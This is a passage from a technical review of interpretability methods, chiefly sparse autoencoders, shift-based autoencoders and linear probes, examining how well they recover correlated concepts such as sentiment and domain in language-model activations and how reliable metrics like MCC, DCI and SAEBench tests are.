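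Real activations may be closer to continuous than the labels suggest. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats concepts such as tense and sentiment as discrete variables that may depend on one another in any way. It shows that, under certain conditions, an activation is approximately a linear mixture of the concepts' log probabilities given the text. These probabilities can vary by degree even when the concept is binary. But such a mixture can be undone in many ways, and the method also relies on sparsity to choose among them.

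### How well the SSAE worked

Joshi and colleagues first tested the SSAE on artificial data with known concepts. They measured recovery by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average absolute correlation between concepts and features when each concept is paired with a different feature to make that average as high as possible. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. With ten concepts, of which up to seven changed at once, the SSAE scored 0.99 and an affine baseline scored 0.77.

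The main experiments used the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model with about two billion parameters. The comparisons included GemmaScope, a collection of sparse autoencoders already trained on large amounts of text, and three common sparse autoencoder variants that Joshi and colleagues trained themselves. Only the linear probe used the concept labels.

| Changes within pairs | SSAE | GemmaScope | Other sparse autoencoders | Linear probe |
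|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.88 |
| Masculine to feminine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.87 |
| Language, gender or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.86 |
| English–French or English–German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71–0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.52–0.60 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.90 |
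| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57–0.78 | 0.97 |

The SSAE had its largest lead on the fourth dataset, CORR(2,1), which is Joshi and colleagues' main evidence that it can separate correlated concepts. The name means that two concepts vary in the dataset, but at most one varies in any pair. The pairs are words for occupations, such as "Doctor" and "Arzt", with equal numbers of English–French and English–German pairs. The two changes are related because both are translations to or from English. But they never occur in the same pair, whereas with sentiment and domain at a correlation of 0.9, most pairs that change one concept also change the other.

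The dataset with language and gender does include pairs that change both. But pairs that change only language, only gender, or both are equally common, so a change in one concept still makes a change in the other less likely. The SSAE's lead on this dataset was also much smaller, at 0.03 over the probe and 0.05 over GemmaScope. Neither experiment tests the SSAE on concepts that tend to change together. Mueller and colleagues' sentences with four labelled concepts allow a more direct test, which the next section covers.

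The result on CORR(2,1) also depended on the language model. On Pythia-70M, the SSAE scored 0.71, a ready-made sparse autoencoder 0.70, the linear probe 0.58, and the other autoencoders 0.52–0.55. The word datasets contained only about 100 to 200 examples each.

On the four more natural datasets, the probe did better than the SSAE with both language models. The gap was small for truthfulness but large for sycophancy, where the probe scored 1.00 on Gemma and 0.98 on Pythia. The SSAE scored 0.43 for sycophancy on Pythia, lower than every other sparse autoencoder. These results give little reason to prefer an SSAE on natural text when labels are available.

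Joshi and colleagues also tested the SSAE's directions for steering. In new pairs that changed a single concept, the SSAE's directions generally matched the actual difference between activations better than other methods' directions did. A direction for English to French learned from occupation words also carried over to words for household objects. In their test on generated text, they counted only gendered words, so the test does not show whether steering changed anything else.

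The propositions assume that the SSAE has exactly as many features as there are varying concepts. The main experiments did not meet this condition, because the number of concepts in real text is unknown. Joshi and colleagues instead gave the SSAE as many features as the activation has dimensions. In a separate test, adding features beyond the number of concepts lowered the MCC from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 on the four word datasets. It is unclear whether the features became more mixed, because steering accuracy rose at the same time.

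Joshi and colleagues call their empirical evidence preliminary and leave large-scale tests on real data to future work. They do not claim that SSAEs generally outperform ordinary sparse autoencoders.

### When ordinary sparse autoencoders are identifiable

Similar conditions apply to ordinary sparse autoencoders, which work on single activations instead of differences. Squires and Ravikumar derive a classical guarantee for the case where each activation contains at most k concepts. If every set of 2k concept directions is linearly independent and every combination of k concepts can occur, the directions are identifiable up to order and scale. The condition involves 2k directions because, if two different sets of k concepts produced the same activation, subtracting one sum from the other would give a combination of up to 2k directions that equals zero, which linear independence rules out.

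The usual sparse autoencoder does not enforce this independence, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to it. Squires and Ravikumar note that one can still check for identifiability after training.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability differently, because nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model. A sparse autoencoder is identifiable in this sense if separate training runs on the same data give nearly the same directions and feature values, apart from order and sign. Such agreement is necessary for recovering the true concepts, since two runs that disagree cannot both be right, but it is not sufficient. If sentiment and domain were perfectly correlated, every run might find the same combined direction a + b.

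Stable directions do not guarantee stable features either. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a set of directions that includes a, b and two mixtures of them, one mostly a and the other mostly b. Any activation in the plane of a and b can be rebuilt equally well from a and b or from the two mixtures, with two features in each case. Two encoders with the same directions available could therefore describe a positive science text differently, one in terms of sentiment and domain and the other in terms of the mixtures.

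To exclude such cases, Nelson and colleagues require directions that are active together to be nearly perpendicular. More precisely, if D contains the directions and z the feature values, the length of Dz must be close to the length of z:

(1 − ε)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖z‖²

The classical version of this condition is impractical to check because it covers every possible combination of features. Their version covers only combinations that occur in the data, including the features of any two observed activations taken together.

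Nelson and colleagues also require diverse co-occurrence. Each feature must sometimes be the only one that two activations share, and no two features may always appear together. This resembles Joshi and colleagues' sufficient support variability, but it applies to the features that the autoencoder has learned rather than to the true concepts. An autoencoder that merged sentiment and domain into one feature could therefore satisfy it, because the merged feature might co-occur with the others in many ways.

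Like the SSAE theory, this one needs sufficient variation in the feature values. Nelson and colleagues found that their original version of this assumption was too weak when they checked their proof in Lean, a proof assistant, and they replaced it. Under the corrected assumption, the directions and features of two runs become identical, up to order and sign, as the reconstruction error approaches zero.

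Current autoencoders fall short of this ideal. Nelson and colleagues trained several on activations from Pythia-160M and compared runs on the same input by overlap, the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. A standard design scored 0.40. A version that allowed negative feature values scored 0.63, and adding a penalty for overlapping directions lowered this to 0.53. On artificial data, their best design scored 0.997.

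More stable features did not separate concepts better in one test. The test takes a probe that relies on a misleading correlation, switches off the features for the unwanted concept, and measures how much this corrects the probe. The standard autoencoder scored 0.38, and the two more stable versions scored 0.33 and 0.35. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test may favour the standard design, in which a value of zero clearly means a concept is absent.

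### Which assumptions one can check

With labels for both concepts, sufficient support variability is easy to check by counting the pairs in which sentiment changes but domain does not, and those in which domain changes but sentiment does not. Without labels, this check is impossible because it requires already knowing the concepts. A researcher who pairs random sentences from a large corpus can reasonably expect both kinds of pair to exist, but cannot know how rare they are. The toy example with yes-or-no concepts shows that their frequency can matter.

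Labels also allow a partial test of linearity. In the toy model, switching a text from another subject to science adds 2b to its activation, whatever its sentiment. One can estimate this change separately for positive and negative texts and compare the two estimates. If they disagree, a single direction for domain cannot describe both.

Some quantities in the SSAE theory are difficult to determine even in a carefully built dataset. Without noise, the number of varying concepts would equal the number of dimensions that the difference vectors span. Real differences contain noise in all dimensions, so one has to choose a cutoff between signal and noise. The theory also sets the sparsity limit β to the true average number of changes, which is normally unknown. Joshi and colleagues chose β by training several times with each setting and selecting those for which the runs agreed. This favours stable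 solutions, which may not be the true ones.

For ordinary sparse autoencoders, one can measure the reconstruction error, the agreement between runs and the angles between features that are active together without using labels. The angles may be a problem for related concepts, because the smallest ε that satisfies Nelson and colleagues' condition for two directions is their cosine. Klein's food and service directions, for example, overlapped far too much for a strong guarantee.

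## How well do probes and sparse autoencoders recover correlated concepts?

The SSAE had not yet been tested on concepts that tend to change together. Mueller and colleagues ran such a test on probes and several kinds of autoencoder. They increased how often positive sentiment and the science domain coincided in the training data, then measured how well the learned features still picked out each concept.

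### A grammar that produces labelled sentences

The sentences come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for rewriting symbols. Generation starts from one symbol that stands for the whole sentence. Each rule lists possible replacements for a symbol, and a random draw picks one of them. This repeats until only words are left.

In this grammar the symbols also carry concept values. For example, a start symbol marked active and present turns into a subject, a verb and an object. The subject symbol, marked science and positive, then turns into "the brilliant scientist", and the full sentence becomes "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings". The rules therefore supply all four labels without manual annotation. Voice and tense determine the template and the verb form, while sentiment and domain determine the choice of words. Some phrases express both sentiment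 and domain, such as "the evil sorcerer", which is negative and fantasy. The sentences are grammatical but sometimes odd, such as "The pleasant surprise is endorsed advantageously by the talented artist."

The training set has 382,459 sentences and the test set 1,007. Two voices, two tenses, three sentiments and four domains make 48 combinations, so each has about 21 test sentences.

Mueller and colleagues created correlations by changing the mix of training sentences so that science and positive sentiment occurred together more often. They used correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. Only the featurizer's training data changed. The language model stayed frozen, and the test sentences remained uncorrelated. A falling score therefore means that the featurizer learned less well from correlated data. The experiment cannot show how correlations in the language model's own training text affected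 its activations.

In the uncorrelated data, about a quarter of the sentences are about science and a third are positive. If those shares stay fixed, a correlation of 0.5 means that 74% of science sentences are positive, up from 33%. Correlations above 0.82 are impossible with these shares, because even if every science sentence were positive, some positive sentences would be about other topics. The training sets with correlations of 0.9 and 1 must therefore also differ from the others in their share of science or positive sentences.

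### The featurizers and what they were compared with

Mueller and colleagues used two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each correlation they trained four kinds of autoencoder, with three random seeds each. Three of the four work on single activations from the middle layer and differ mainly in the encoder:

- The ReLU autoencoder is the standard design described earlier.
- The Top-K autoencoder keeps the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. Here k was 128.
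- SpADE gives each feature a reference point in the activation space. A function called sparsemax converts the distances to these points into feature values, and only features whose points are relatively close get a value above zero.

ReLU sparse autoencoders work best if a flat boundary separates the texts that have a concept from those that don't, and Top-K ones work best if concepts differ in direction. SpADE can also handle more irregular shapes.

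The fourth kind is the SSAE, which learns from differences between activations. Mueller and colleagues paired each training sentence with another at random. In uncorrelated data, such a pair differs in 2.4 of the four concepts on average, so the changes are not very sparse. Mueller and colleagues also trained the SSAE on the final layer, where Joshi and colleagues had developed it, so a better score could come from the layer instead of the method. They acknowledge this problem, but report that the other autoencoders tended to do worse on the final layer in pilot experiments.

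For comparison with the autoencoders, a supervised logistic-regression probe was trained for each of the 11 concept values. For each probe, sentences from the larger class were discarded until both classes were the same size, for example until positive sentences were as common as all others. This does not remove the association between positive sentiment and science. In both models, the probes classified their own concept values almost perfectly and performed at chance on the other concepts. The middle layer therefore represents all four concepts linearly, so an autoencoder's low score cannot be due to their absence.

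The three unsupervised comparisons were an autoencoder with random weights, the individual entries of the activation, and public autoencoders trained on large collections of natural text. The public ones were a ReLU autoencoder for Pythia and GemmaScope for Gemma.

The autoencoders differed greatly in sparsity. These are the test-set figures after uncorrelated training. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reconstructs (for the SSAE, the variation in the differences).

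| Autoencoder | Features at zero, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia | Features at zero, Gemma | Variance explained, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 58.7% | 99.6% | 49.6% | 98.7% |
| Top-K | 97.6% | 94.2% | 99.4% | 78.1% |
| SpADE | 58.8% | 99.7% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| SSAE | 98.8% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 98.8% |
| Public, natural text | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 93.6% |

The ReLU autoencoders were hardly sparse, with 40–50% of their features active at a time. The public autoencoder for Pythia has the same design, but only 0.2% of its features are active at a time. Any weakness of the ReLU autoencoders in this experiment may therefore be due more to the strength of the sparsity penalty than to ReLU.

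Correlated training data also made some autoencoders worse at rebuilding activations from the uncorrelated test set. On Gemma, the variance explained fell from 78% to 73% for Top-K and from 91% to 85% for SpADE as the correlation rose from 0 to 1. It hardly changed for the ReLU autoencoder or the SSAE.

### The mean correlation coefficient

The first score is a variant of the MCC from the SSAE experiments. For each concept value, such as positive, one finds the feature whose activation correlates most strongly with the label on the training data, ignoring the sign:

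f̂ⱼ = the feature fᵢ with the largest |corr(fᵢ, zⱼ)| on the training data

The score is the average correlation of these selected features with their labels on the test data:

MCC = (1/n) Σⱼ corr(f̂ⱼ, zⱼ) on the test data

Selecting and scoring features on separate data prevents a feature from scoring well merely because it fit the sentences used to select it. Mueller and colleagues average the correlations first over the values of each concept and then over the four concepts, so domain counts as much as tense although it has twice as many values. Science therefore has a weight of 1/16 and positive sentiment 1/12. If the correlations for both dropped from 1 to 0 and nothing else changed, the MCC would fall by only 0.15, so it is worth looking at the two correlations separately, as Mueller and colleagues also do.

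Mixing and splitting both lower the MCC. If sentiment s and domain d are balanced and uncorrelated, a mixed feature equal to s + r·d has a correlation of 1/√(1 + r²) with sentiment, which is 0.71 when it responds equally to both. A split feature might be active on exactly half of the positive sentences and no others. It makes no false detections, but if a third of all sentences are positive, its correlation with the label is only 0.63.

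A probe that responds slightly to a second concept still tracks its target closely. The linear discriminant in the earlier example, trained at a correlation of 0.9, responded to domain 0.31 times as strongly as to sentiment. Without noise, its output would have a correlation of 0.96 with sentiment.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version of the MCC, in which each feature can represent only one concept. Mueller and colleagues let every concept value choose its best feature independently, so a single mixed feature can count twice. A featurizer whose only useful feature was s + d would score 0.71 for these two concepts by their method and 0.35 by the standard one.

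### Disentanglement and completeness

To tell mixing from splitting, Mueller and colleagues used four scores from two earlier papers. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) introduced disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) added explicitness and size. Mueller and colleagues left out size, which only compares the number of concepts with the number of features.

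The first step is to train a classifier to predict each concept from all the features, and to record how important each feature is. Rᵢⱼ is the importance of feature i for concept j. The importances are never negative, and for each concept they add up to 1. Mueller and colleagues measured importance with a method from decision trees, which scores a feature by how well splitting the data on it separates the classes.

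Disentanglement measures whether a feature serves one concept. Divide the feature's importances by their total, so that they add up to 1 across the K concepts:

Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

The sum is the negative of the entropy, which measures how evenly the importance is spread. Dᵢ is 1 if the feature matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score D is the average of the Dᵢ values, weighted by each feature's share of the total importance, so features that predict nothing have no effect on it.

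Completeness measures whether a concept sits in one feature. Here the importances already add up to 1, and the logarithm's base is the number of features, L:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

The overall score C is the plain average over concepts. In both formulas, terms with zero importance count as zero.

A small example with two concepts and four features shows how the scores work:

| Feature | Importance for sentiment | Importance for domain | Weight | Dᵢ |
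|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1 |

Only feature 3 serves both concepts. It has a quarter of the total weight, so D is 0.75. Completeness is 0.25 for sentiment, which is spread over three features, and 0.59 for domain, which is mostly in one. The average, C, is 0.42. If feature 4 took over feature 3's part of domain, D would rise to 1 because every feature would serve a single concept, but completeness for sentiment would remain at 0.25.

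The matrix has a single column for domain, which has four values. An autoencoder with one feature for each domain would therefore score less than 1 on completeness, though not by much if it had many features in total. With 5,000 features, spreading domain evenly over four of them gives a score of 0.84, and spreading it evenly over ten gives 0.73.

Informativeness measures whether the features contain the concept at all. It is 1 minus the prediction error, which in Mueller and colleagues' implementation is simply the classifier's accuracy. Explicitness measures how simple a classifier can be and still find the concept. One trains classifiers of increasing capacity κ, such as deeper and deeper decision trees, and plots their losses. If A is the area between this curve and the lowest loss reached, then

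Eⱼ = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_baseline − ℓ_best)]

where ℓ_baseline is the loss of an uninformed guess and ℓ_best the lowest loss possible. Suppose that classifiers of capacity 1, 2 and 3 have losses of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the baseline is 0.5 and the lowest possible loss is 0. Then A is 0.1 and E is 0.8. If the simplest classifier had already reached the lowest loss, E would be 1.

These scores correspond to the levels of identifiability in the theory. Eastwood and colleagues showed that if informativeness and explicitness are perfect, and the simplest classifier considered is linear, then the features are an invertible linear mixture of the concepts. Such features can still have a disentanglement of 0 if each contains equal amounts of every concept. Recovering the concepts up to order and sign also requires perfect disentanglement and completeness.

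### What the autoencoders recovered

Probes had the highest MCC, usually by a wide margin, until the training correlation reached about 0.9. They also did best on science and positive sentiment individually. Mueller and colleagues conclude that someone who knows beforehand which concepts to look for should use a supervised method. The MCC favors the probe because the probe learns from the labels and can combine every entry of the activation, whereas an autoencoder has to represent each concept value with one feature.

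The SSAE was the best or nearly the best of the unsupervised methods. The Top-K autoencoder also did well, although it was weaker on positive sentiment. The difference in layers makes it hard to attribute the SSAE's result to its identifiability guarantee, which was the reason Mueller and colleagues had expected it to outperform the others.

Contrary to a second expectation, autoencoders trained on the generated sentences scored about the same as the public ones. Their task should have been easier, since so few concepts vary in these sentences. The SSAE did better than the public autoencoder on Pythia but not on Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a large enough general dataset may make it unnecessary to collect texts for particular concepts. This is plausible for sentiment and tense, which are common in ordinary text, but the experiment included no rare concepts.

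The other scores help explain why the autoencoders' MCCs were far from 1. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every kind of autoencoder, but completeness was relatively low. This means that most concepts were spread over several features, even though most features represented only one concept. Mueller and colleagues had predicted this kind of feature splitting. In terms of the theory, the autoencoders recovered the concepts up to a linear transformation but not up to order and sign.

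The original activations scored worse than the autoencoders on these measures. They must have contained the information, because the linear probes recovered every concept value from them almost perfectly. Their main weakness was presumably poor disentanglement, which would fit the old observation that individual neurons respond to several unrelated things.

High explicitness may partly reflect the number of features, because a linear classifier with more inputs has more weights to adjust. On images of a robot arm's surroundings, Eastwood and colleagues found that explicitness rose from 0.72 for an autoencoder with ten features to 0.93 for one with 500, while informativeness barely changed (0.99 and 1.0).

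### About ten features for one concept value

Mueller and colleagues measured how far the splitting went with k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that use at most k features. They chose the features by training a sparsity-penalized probe on the full feature vector and keeping the k features with the largest weights. They then increased k to see when extra features stopped improving the probe.

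Probe performance began to level off at around ten features for the Top-K, SpADE, SSAE and public autoencoders, by which point the probes had recovered most of the performance of an ordinary probe on the full activation. Probes on the ReLU features were still improving between 10 and 50 features, as one might expect when about half of the features are active at once. Probes on individual neurons also needed more dimensions, although the difference was smaller for Pythia. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because ten neurons are a much larger share of Pythia's activation.

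Each of these probes detects a single value, such as science, so the splitting goes well beyond one feature per domain. Mueller and colleagues suggest that such concepts may need more than one dimension, which would be unsurprising given how varied science and positive sentiment are. A more mundane possibility is that the splitting reflects the grammar, which expresses positive sentiment through particular subjects, verbs and closing phrases. A feature that responds to "celebrates" need not respond to "with remarkable success".

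Splitting is the more likely reason that a probe needs many features, because the disentanglement scores are high. Mixing could also be the reason, since a probe may need several mixed features to cancel out the unwanted concepts.

K-sparse probes came close to the ordinary probe with about ten SSAE or Top-K features, so most of the autoencoders' disadvantage in MCC came from matching each concept value to a single feature. A single science feature in a sparse autoencoder will usually capture only part of what the autoencoder represents about science. This also matters for steering, because researchers commonly steer with a single feature.

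### How much correlation is too much?

Mueller and colleagues write that probes and SpADE keep a consistent MCC up to a correlation of 0.5 and then degrade, but also that probes remain the best method up to 0.9. Both statements can be true if the MCC of probes starts to fall above 0.5 but stays higher than that of the other methods up to 0.9. The experiment tested no correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, so it cannot show where in that range the decline begins.

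The simple model of a linear discriminant with low noise predicts a similar pattern. Ignoring noise, its leakage ratios correspond to test correlations of about 1.00, 0.96 and 0.71 for training correlations of 0.5, 0.9 and 1, so most of the drop occurs as the training correlation rises from 0.9 to 1.

Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with past tense and passive voice as the correlated pair, and the results suggest that this pattern extends beyond science and positive sentiment. Probes again did best by far, and their performance dropped sharply from 0.9. Top-K was again among the best of the autoencoders trained on the generated sentences, along with the SSAE. But this time the public autoencoders were far better at recovering past tense, especially on Gemma. So whether generated and natural training text work about equally well, as they did in the first experiment, depends on the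 concept.

The SSAE's MCC stayed about the same as the correlation rose to 1. Mueller and colleagues say the SSAE's theory predicts this, but at a correlation of 1 the theory no longer guarantees separate features for science and positive sentiment, because the two always change together.

However, the MCC could stay steady even if the SSAE merged science and positive sentiment into one feature. The other nine concept values make up 85% of the score, and a merged feature that responded equally to science and positive sentiment would still have a correlation of about 0.7 with each of them on the test data. If the SSAE's best separate features for these two values had correlations no higher than that, merging them would not lower the score.

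In the first version of their study, from December 2025, Mueller and colleagues advised caution when concepts had a correlation above 0.5. In the later version, they conclude that with the best architecture, correlated concepts may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly complete. The earlier advice is safer for probes, because their performance may start to decline at any correlation above 0.5. The later advice rests largely on the SSAE's steady average, which could hide that the SSAE has merged the two correlated concepts.

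## Can the disentanglement scores be trusted when concepts are correlated?

Suppose that a feature is the average of two concepts, z₁ and z₂, which each have variance 1 and have a correlation of ρ with each other. Halving a feature doesn't change its correlations, so one can work with the sum. The covariance of z₁ with z₁ + z₂ is 1 + ρ, and the variance of the sum is 2 + 2ρ. This gives

corr(z₁, z₁ + z₂) = (1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2)

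and the same for z₂. The result is 0.71 at ρ = 0, 0.87 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.97 at ρ = 0.9. The feature contains equal parts of both concepts in every case, but at 0.9 it looks like a nearly perfect feature for either one.

The derivation comes from *Who Guards the Guardians?*, in which Joshi and colleagues test the scores instead of the featurizers. Unequal mixtures behave similarly. The correlation of z₁ + 0.5z₂ with z₁ rises from 0.89 at ρ = 0 to 0.99 at ρ = 0.9. It also approaches 1 as ρ approaches −1, because z₂ is then almost −z₁ and the mixture is almost 0.5z₁.

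### Four tests with encoders of known quality

Joshi and colleagues drew random concept values and, in place of a trained encoder, used a fixed rule to calculate the features from them, such as rescaling each concept or mixing all of them with a matrix. They therefore knew how good each encoder was and could attribute any wrong result to the score. Most of their experiments used five concepts and 1,000 samples. They focused on the MCC, the disentanglement part of DCI, and R², the share of the concepts' variance that a regression on all the features explains.

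In the first test, Joshi and colleagues varied the correlation between the concepts and kept the encoder fixed. The MCC of a mixed encoder rose with the correlation, to as much as 0.97, almost matching a perfect encoder's. The disentanglement score instead fell almost to zero for even moderately mixed encoders, which they count as an error because these encoders had lost no information. A low score is correct for someone who wants separate concepts, but if nearly every mixed encoder scores close to zero, the score can't show which of two encoders is less mixed.

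R² hardly changed with the correlation, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated concepts. However, R² is 1 for any invertible linear mixture of the concepts as well as for a perfect encoder, so it cannot show whether the concepts are separate.

The second test removed concepts from the encoder. With ten concepts, the MCC stayed at 1.0 even when the encoder kept only one, because the standard version averages only over matched pairs. R² fell in proportion to the number of concepts lost, as it should, but only when the concepts were independent. If an encoder drops the science domain but keeps a positive sentiment feature whose correlation with it is 0.9, a regression still explains 81% of the variance in science.

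Joshi and colleagues prove that disentanglement stays at 1 in this test, since a lost concept adds no importance to any feature, but in their experiment it declined steadily. The difference may come from how the importances are scaled. In Mueller and colleagues' version, the importances for each concept must add up to 1, even if no feature predicts that concept. The importance for a lost concept then consists of noise spread over unrelated features, which lowers the score.

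The third test added features while keeping the number of concepts fixed. The disentanglement of a mixed encoder rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per concept to about 0.80 with ten, although every feature was still a mixture. This is probably because a large set of random mixtures contains a few that are mostly one concept. In a space of five concepts, the best of eight random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.75 with a given concept, and the best of 50 has a cosine of about 0.9. A classifier will rely on these few features, so they dominate the score, which weights features by importance. The higher score is partly accurate, because the most useful features are less mixed. But it reflects little of how mixed the other features are, and even a feature with a cosine of 0.9 has considerable weight on other concepts.

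In a different version of this test, the MCC understated how well the concepts were separated. Each concept had its own group of features, with no mixing between groups, and the group was enough to recover the concept perfectly. Because the MCC compares each concept with a single feature, it was about 0.85 with two features per concept and 0.65 with ten, while disentanglement stayed near 1.

The fourth test used features that were pure noise. With half as many features as samples, the MCC was 0.83. R² stayed close to zero, and disentanglement rose moderately in some settings.

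Noise can score well because the MCC searches for the best match. In a sample of n texts, the correlation between two unrelated variables varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of m such chance correlations is about

√(2 log m / n)

where log is the natural logarithm. This value grows slowly with the number of features and shrinks as the sample gets larger. With 4,096 features and 300 texts, for example, it is 0.24.

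Joshi and colleagues conclude that the MCC is unreliable whenever there are more than about a tenth as many features as samples. Their formula does not support this general rule, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of features rather than the number itself. They list the formula's value of 0.48 next to the measured 0.83, but that value is for only 10 features and 20 samples. With 5,000 features and 10,000 samples, the ratio is the same but the formula gives 0.04.

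Even for 20 samples, 0.83 is surprisingly high, since the largest of ten chance correlations is typically about 0.4. This value would make more sense if they had calculated the MCC on just the fifth of the samples they held out for testing other scores, but they don't say they did.

### What this means for the four-concept experiment

*Who Guards the Guardians?* shares three authors with the experiment on sentiment, domain, voice and tense, but neither study applies the four tests to that experiment, so the conclusions here are inferences from the two studies. The tests also used continuous concepts, whereas the experiment's four concepts are discrete.

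Mueller and colleagues avoided the first problem because the concepts were uncorrelated in their test sentences. On those sentences, an equal mixture of science and positive sentiment scores only about 0.7. If the two concepts had had a correlation of 0.9 in the test sentences, the same mixture would have scored about 0.97, and the drop in the probes' MCC at high correlations would have been much harder to see.

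Noise is not a serious concern either, because Mueller and colleagues chose the features on one set of sentences and scored them on another. Even if they had chosen the features on the test set, pure noise would have scored only 0.13 to 0.14 by the formula. This is less than the ratio of features to samples might suggest. The sparsity figures imply that the Top-K autoencoders had about 5,000 features for Pythia and 21,000 for Gemma, compared with 1,007 test sentences.

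Their version of the MCC should also fall when a concept is lost. It averages over every concept value, and a value that no feature captures would contribute a correlation near zero.

Choosing features on the training data causes another problem if the concepts are correlated in those data, as the description of the method suggests. Suppose an autoencoder has a science feature whose correlation with science is 0.8, and the split sentiment feature from the earlier example, whose correlation with positive sentiment is 0.63. If science and positive sentiment have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, the science feature has a correlation of about 0.72 with positive sentiment, so it is chosen as the sentiment feature. It then scores about zero on the uncorrelated test set, although the autoencoder has a usable sentiment feature. The selection could therefore cause some of the decline in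 an autoencoder's MCC at high correlations. It can't explain the decline for probes, because each probe is trained for a particular concept value and needs no selection.

The third test also supports the earlier explanation that the autoencoders had low MCCs because they spread each concept value over about ten features. An encoder that did this without any mixing had an MCC of only 0.65.

The high disentanglement scores are harder to defend. In the simulation, ten features per concept were enough to give a mixed encoder a score of 0.80. The Top-K autoencoders had more than 1,000 features for each of the four concepts, far more than Joshi and colleagues tried. Most of these features are probably unrelated to the four concepts, but a few fairly pure ones could be enough for a high score.

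Width does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the original activations also have many more entries than there are concepts (512 in Pythia and 2,304 in Gemma), yet they had lower disentanglement than the autoencoders. A better comparison would be an untrained autoencoder with the same width and sparsity. Without that comparison, the scores are reasonable evidence that the autoencoders separate concepts better than individual neurons do, but weak evidence that most of their features represent only one concept.

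### Two benchmark tests that failed an audit

Researchers seldom have four labels for every text, so they often use SAEBench, a standard collection of tests, to compare sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of SAEBench's measures of overall quality, two of which are meant to show whether an autoencoder has separated related concepts.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. For example, one trains a probe for a profession on texts in which profession and gender always go together, so it can use either. One then finds the N features that differ most between the two genders, sets them to zero and tests the probe on balanced texts. The score compares the result with a fair probe trained on data without the bias:

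SCR = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (fair accuracy − biased accuracy)

If the biased probe has an accuracy of 60%, the fair one 90% and the corrected one 75%, the score is 0.5. N is usually 10.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several classes of the same kind, such as four professions. It then finds the N features whose removal most damages one profession's probe, removes them, and measures the accuracy of all four probes again. The score is the drop in accuracy for the chosen profession minus the average drop for the other three. For example, a drop of 30 percentage points for the chosen profession and an average of 5 for the other three gives a score of 0.25.

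Chanin first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. With N = 10, TPP scores averaged only 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.010. SCR was steadier, but two autoencoders still had to differ by about 0.03 for a single run of each to tell them apart. Nelson and colleagues found differences of about this size between their autoencoders on a test of this kind.

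Chanin then followed four autoencoders through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With N = 500, both scores fell as training continued, as if the autoencoders were getting worse. SCR also fell for two of the four at the usual N = 10.

The most direct check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on them and measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. These are the rank correlations between that match and the two benchmark scores, for concepts that the autoencoders should have been able to learn:

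| Features removed | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | 0.60 |

TPP looks better when N is large, but its correlation with quality at large N was even stronger when the classes were based on directions too rare for the autoencoders to learn. SCR seems acceptable at N = 10, but a perfect autoencoder, which Chanin built from the true directions, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variations of the artificial data.

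One possible cause is that the tests remove a fixed number of features. A perfect autoencoder represents the unwanted concept in one or two features, so removing ten also deletes several unrelated ones. Chanin advises against using either test. Without the two tests, SAEBench is less useful for studying correlated concepts, since SCR is the test that most directly involves them.

K-sparse probing did better. A version with 113 tasks was the most reliable test in the audit, with scores that varied by only about 0.2% between seeds. This is encouraging for the ten-feature finding, which came from the same kind of probe. But sparse probing could not distinguish good autoencoders from very good ones. On the artificial data, probes using 16 features classified single concepts with over 99% accuracy for nearly all the autoencoders, even though the average cosine between the autoencoders' directions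 and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Comparisons with random baselines

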